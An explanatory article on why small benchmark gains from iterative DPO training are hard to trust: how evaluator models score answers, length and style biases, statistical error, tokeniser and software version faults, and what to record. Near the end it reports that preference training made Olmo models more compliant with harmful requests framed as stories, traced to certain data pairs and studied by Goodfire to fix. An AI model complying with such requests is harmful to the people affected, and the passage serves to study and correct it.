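The evidence that a later round helped is often a gain of only a point or two on a benchmark. A difference that small can come from the choice of test prompts, a software update or a change of evaluator, even if the extra round had no effect.

### How the three chat benchmarks score a model

On AlpacaEval 2, the model being tested and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 prompts. An evaluator, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, receives both answers in random order and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

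Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard by selecting 500 difficult prompts from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. An evaluator model writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early GPT-4. It judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and each time gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A Bradley–Terry model converts the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate, and repeated random resampling of the verdicts gives the margin of error.

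*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench. The benchmark has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, spread evenly over eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In the usual version, GPT-4 grades each answer on its own from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of all 160 grades. If GPT-4 gives one extra point to 16 of the 160 answers, the score rises by 0.1.

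| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80, with two turns each |
| Compared with | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | Nothing |
| Evaluator's output | Probability of a win | One of five verdicts, in both orders | Grade from 1 to 10 for each turn |
| Correction for length | Yes, in the length-controlled version | Optional | No |
| Model pairs told apart, % | 83.2 | 87.4 | 22.6 |

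For the last row, Li, Chiang and colleagues compared 20 well-known models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 chat, and counted the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Successive rounds of one pipeline are much more alike than these models, so all three benchmarks should distinguish the rounds less well, and MT-Bench is especially weak evidence about a single round.

Two groups can also score the same benchmark differently. The original Arena-Hard scoring penalises heavy losses more than narrow ones, but *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation that treats them the same. Suppose a model wins 250 comparisons narrowly and loses 250 heavily. Its win rate is 50% if every verdict counts equally, but 25% if a heavy verdict counts three times as much as a narrow one.

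### How the length adjustment works

To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the evaluator's preferences:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi\,\tanh\frac{|z_m|-|z_b|}{s} \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

- $q$ is the predicted probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on prompt $x$.
- $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the overall difference in quality.
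- $|z_m|$ and $|z_b|$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length.
- $\phi$ measures how much length sways the evaluator when it grades this model.
- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ measures how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

They then set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 prompts. Suppose the quality term is −1, φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. Ignoring prompt difficulty, the predicted chance of a win is 40% with the length term and 27% without it.

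To test the length adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The older GPT-4 0613's length-controlled rate still varied from 21.6% to 33.8%. Part of that variation may be a real difference in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. The adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

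The length adjustment is least reliable for models that write very long answers. The regression estimates the length coefficient φ separately for each model, using variation in the length difference between its answers and the baseline's. If nearly all of the model's answers are far longer, the length term hardly varies, and its effect can't be separated from that of quality. A penalty that keeps φ small then causes the model's advantage to be attributed to quality, so the adjusted score is too high. This may have happened in the OpenChat run in which answers grew to nearly three times the length of GPT-4's.

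### What the evaluators get wrong

Length is only one aspect of style. Li, Chiang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detailed answers, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5 without any training. When they controlled for answer length and the use of headings, bold text and lists in the scoring model, the same instruction changed the score from 41.7 to 39.8. A pipeline that teaches a model to write long, heavily formatted answers could therefore raise its score on the standard version, which lacks these controls, by as much as many of the gains in earlier sections.

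Evaluators also miss substantive errors. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to simple mathematics questions in 14 of 20 cases, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. On the difficult answer pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's evaluation prompt chose correctly only 57% of the time. Automatic evaluators have sometimes given high scores to answers that contain almost no information. The *alpaca-eval* package page warns that AlpacaEval's prompts may not represent advanced use, that evaluators may favour style over factual accuracy, and that AlpacaEval shouldn't be the only basis for decisions such as releasing a model.

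Changing the evaluator can change scores substantially without changing the ranking. Dubois and colleagues had three evaluators grade the same answers from five models. GPT-4 0613's win rate was 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large, but all three evaluators ranked the models in the same order. Evaluators are much more likely to agree on the order of five quite different models than on the order of two rounds of the same pipeline.

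Many papers in 2026 still use the original evaluators. He, Zhou and colleagues list GPT-4 Turbo as the default for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and GPT-4 for MT-Bench. This keeps new scores roughly comparable with old ones, but these evaluators are well behind the best current models. *TPMM-DPO* instead used GPT-4.1-nano for some of its comparisons, and Oh and colleagues used three GPT-5 models. *FairJudge* (2026) also lists several models trained specifically to evaluate answers, including Prometheus and Auto-J. Open models of this kind make replication easier because a group can store the weights and use exactly the same evaluator years later.

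### How large a gain has to be

Yuan and colleagues' raw win rate rose from 15.38% to 20.44% in their second DPO round. To see how much of that could be chance, treat each of the 805 comparisons as a win or a loss and the two models' results as independent. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance error, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1538\times 0.8462}{805}+\frac{0.2044\times 0.7956}{805}}\approx 0.019$$

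or 1.9 points. The gain of 5.1 points is 2.7 standard errors, so luck with the prompts is an unlikely explanation. A 2-point gain would be only about one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about 30% of such comparisons, and it would take roughly 2,800 prompts to make a 2-point gain stand out by the usual standard of 1.96 standard errors. These figures are slightly pessimistic, because AlpacaEval averages probabilities, which vary less than plain wins and losses with the same average.

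The bigger simplification is independence. Both models answer the same prompts, and an easy prompt tends to be easy for both. A paired comparison looks at each prompt separately and ignores those on which the two models had the same result. If the outcomes differ on a share $D$ of the $n$ prompts and the win rates differ by $d$, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{D-d^2}{n}}$$

| Prompts with different outcomes, % | Standard error, points | A 5-point gain, in standard errors | A 2-point gain, in standard errors |
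|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (as with independent results) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 2.0 |

On 805 prompts, a 2-point gain can be distinguished from chance only if the two models' results differ on no more than about 8% of the prompts. Results from two successive rounds may differ this little, but readers can check only if the researchers publish the results for each prompt.

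Pairing results by task can make a gain easier to detect. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a coding agent solved 64.4% of 250 software tasks with GPT-5.1 and 70.8% with GPT-5.2, and the outcomes differed on 17.6% of the tasks. The standard error of the 6.4-point gain is 4.2 points if we treat the results as independent and 2.6 if we pair them, so the gain exceeds two standard errors only in the second case.

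Pairing says nothing about variation between training runs, because it compares two particular sets of weights. Suppose that a method's score varies with a standard deviation of 2 points from one random seed to another, and that the paired error from the prompts is 1 point. If a group trains one model with each of two methods, the standard error of the difference between the methods is

$$\sqrt{2^2+2^2+1^2}=3\ \text{points}$$

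It would still be 2.8 points with an unlimited number of prompts, so only more training runs can reduce it much. The assumed 2 points may be too low, because one of Oh and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of 15.9 points between seeds.

These calculations cast doubt on some recent results. He, Zhou and colleagues proposed giving each preference pair its own β, based on other language models' estimates of how large and how certain the difference between the answers was. The best version of their method beat DPO with a tuned β by 1.07 points on Gemma-3-4B-IT and by 0.10 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They chose that version from at least nine candidates by its score on AlpacaEval 2 itself, but tried only three values of β for ordinary DPO. The default version of their method scored slightly below tuned DPO on all three models for which they report both. The results are consistent with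 the method having no advantage in score, although it avoids tuning β separately for each model.

### How a score can change when the weights do not

The settings for generating answers vary between papers. For AlpacaEval 2, *SimPO* (2024) used temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for different groups of models. *RainbowPO* (2024) and *Icon²* (2025) both used 0.7, but *RainbowPO* also limited each choice to the most probable tokens that together made up 10% of the probability. This often leaves only one token, so the model almost always writes its most likely answer. *Icon²* had no such limit and instead penalised repetition. These differences can matter, since Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* that always choosing the most likely token beat random sampling on most of the tasks they tested.

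Users of SimPO's released models ran into a less visible problem. Llama 3's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, marks the beginning of a prompt with a special start-of-text token. The released Llama 3 models used the first version of this tokeniser. With the updated version, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, sometimes put two start tokens at the beginning. This can change a score in five steps:

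1. The chat template, which formats the conversation, writes a start token into the text.
2. The software passes this text to the tokeniser, which adds another start token.
3. The model receives a prompt that differs slightly from those it saw in training, so the probabilities of the next token shift.
4. Where two tokens were almost equally likely, the shift can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.
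5. The evaluator grades a different answer.

nike00811 (2025), who proposed a fix for vLLM, described how its chat function caused the duplication. It is unclear how many points the extra token costs, but the fault is easy to detect by looking at the first few tokens of a prompt.

The prompt format in testing has to match the one used in training, so adding even a single start (BOS) token can be wrong. In a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, the RLHFlow team explained that the Llama 3 tokeniser had changed twice since their project and that they had trained their model without any start token. Software that adds one, as it should for Meta's own model, would therefore format prompts incorrectly for theirs.

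The evaluation software can change a score too. According to SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, a summary of the project's code repository, reproducing the AlpacaEval 2 results requires version 0.6.2 of the alpaca-eval library because of later changes. A library like this prepares the evaluator's input, reads its output and calculates the adjusted win rate, so an update to any of these steps can change the score for the same answers.

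*Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) traced a similar fault to the order in which questions were grouped into batches. The same Mistral-7B weights had different accuracy under two versions of LM Eval Harness, a widely used test program, because the newer version had changed that order. Restoring the old order restored the old scores, while changing the numerical precision made no significant difference.

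Recording the exact version of a commercial evaluator may not be enough to make an experiment repeatable. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment with the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. A measure of the evaluator's influence on an adapting AI agent averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. That is possible, but a fault elsewhere in the experiment could also have produced eight exact zeros. A group that had saved the evaluator's raw outputs from both months could much more easily find the cause.

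### What to record

He, Zhou and colleagues' paper includes a checklist for making this kind of work repeatable. It asks for:

- exact dataset versions, the scripts that prepared them and the number of examples excluded;
- the raw output of every model that labelled data, including failed requests;
- the exact rule for combining those outputs;
- the β assigned to each pair, or at least a statistical summary;
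- a statement of which models labelled the data and which graded the results, to show any overlap;
- the exact version of the benchmark code and the evaluator's full prompt.

They also recommend recording the time and server location of requests to commercial models, since a model can change while its name stays the same. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that some of its results depended on the version of the program that sent the requests, so that version should be recorded too.

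He, Zhou and colleagues trained once on a fixed dataset, so their checklist leaves out much of what happens in an iterative pipeline. The table below combines their advice with the settings that mattered in earlier sections.

| Part of the pipeline | What to record |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Exact version of the weights and tokeniser; chat template; the first few tokens of a formatted prompt |
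| Prompts | Dataset version, filters, and which prompts each round used |
| Sampling | Answers per prompt, temperature, other sampling limits, maximum length, software version; all the answers |
| Judge | Exact model and version, date, full prompt; every raw score and failure; how scores were combined |
| Pairs | Pairing rule, treatment of ties, number of prompts dropped in each round; the pairs themselves |
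| Training | Starting model and reference model for each round; loss, β, learning rate and schedule, batch size, number of updates; full or low-rank training; every random seed |
| Choice of model | Rule for choosing the checkpoint and the round, the data used for it, and the scores of all candidates |
| Evaluation | Library version, evaluator and date, settings for generating answers, whether each answer is a single sample or the best of several (as in Snorkel's leaderboard entry); every answer and verdict |
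| Search | All settings tried for each method, including the baselines |

If a group can save only one thing besides the settings and the final weights, it should probably save the model's answers to the test prompts. At 2,000 characters each, the 805 answers for AlpacaEval 2 take up about 1.6 megabytes. When two groups get different scores, each can grade the other's answers. If the gap disappears when the same evaluator grades both sets, the cause was the grading. Otherwise, they need to look at the training or at how each group generated its answers.

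### A small experiment to separate the causes

Suppose a team repeats a pipeline with a cheaper judge and a newer evaluator, and the result is four points lower than the original. One run can't show whether the judge, the evaluator or the random seed was responsible. Eight training runs can give a fairly good idea:

1. Choose two judges, A and B, and keep every other setting the same.
2. Run the whole pipeline four times with each judge, using a new seed every time. Start again from round one in each run, because reusing a first-round model hides some of the variation.
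3. Fix the number of rounds and the checkpoint rule in advance.
4. Have each of the eight final models, and the starting model, answer the test prompts once.
5. Have two evaluators, X and Y, grade the same answers.

The length-controlled win rates below are invented to show how to read the result.

| Judge and evaluator | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, evaluator X | 30 | 33 | 31 | 34 | 32 |
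| Judge A, evaluator Y | 24 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 27 |
| Judge B, evaluator X | 28 | 31 | 27 | 30 | 29 |
| Judge B, evaluator Y | 27 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 28 |

The variation within each row comes from the seed, with some noise from sampling the answers. Under evaluator X, the standard deviation is 1.8 points for both judges, and judge A leads by 3 points with a standard error of 1.3. This lead is suggestive, but with only eight runs it falls just short of the usual significance threshold.

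The effect of the evaluator is easier to measure, because both evaluators grade the same answers and the differences between runs largely cancel out. X gives the models trained with judge A an average of 5 points more than Y does, but gives those trained with judge B only 1 point more. The 4-point difference between these gaps has a standard error of 0.6. Evaluator X clearly favours the models trained with judge A, perhaps because X and A both reward a certain style. A team that used only X would have concluded that A was the better judge, but might have concluded the opposite if it had used only Y.

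Grading the same set of answers twice would show how much noise comes from the evaluator, and generating another set from one of the models would show how much comes from sampling. Recording the starting model's scores lets readers calculate gains, which are easier to compare with other papers.

Grading is cheaper and faster than training. Li, Chiang and colleagues put the cost of AlpacaEval at about $10 per model in 2024, so 18 gradings would cost about $180 at that price. The eight training runs would take roughly eight days on a four-GPU machine if each took about a day, as Tu and colleagues' six-round mathematics run did.

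### What a full release makes possible

A complete record lets other people repeat a pipeline, and releasing the data and intermediate models also lets them change one part and see the effect. Ai2, the research institute behind the Olmo models, described an example in September 2026. It has released the Olmo 3 models with checkpoints from different stages of training, the training recipes, the Dolci preference dataset with every chosen and rejected answer, and a standard set of evaluations, OLMES.

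Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used these releases to investigate a side effect of preference training, which had improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in Dolci whose chosen answer complied with such a request and whose rejected answer discouraged it. The researchers then changed the data and tested whether this reduced harmful compliance while preserving the general improvement.

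Researchers have also developed a way to predict from the preference data, before a full training run, which behaviours the training would strengthen. The method revealed changes that nobody had thought to test for, including a greater likelihood of writing one specific kind of crude fan fiction. Neither a benchmark score nor a list of training settings would have shown these changes.

Ai2 has an interest in showing that its releases are useful, but they clearly help outside researchers. Leon Bergen, a researcher at Goodfire, said the team could change one component and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints, so it didn't have to guess which part of the pipeline had caused an effect. Without the original data and intermediate models, an outside group would have to rebuild the whole pipeline first, and any difference it found might come from the rebuilding.

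Olmo 3 used only one stage of DPO. For an iterative pipeline, an equivalent release would include the answers, scores, pairs and model from every round. Another group could then start from the original round-two model and repeat only round three, or train on the original pairs with its own code. If its result matched the original when it used the released pairs but not when it generated new ones, the difference would have to come from the sampling, judging or pairing.
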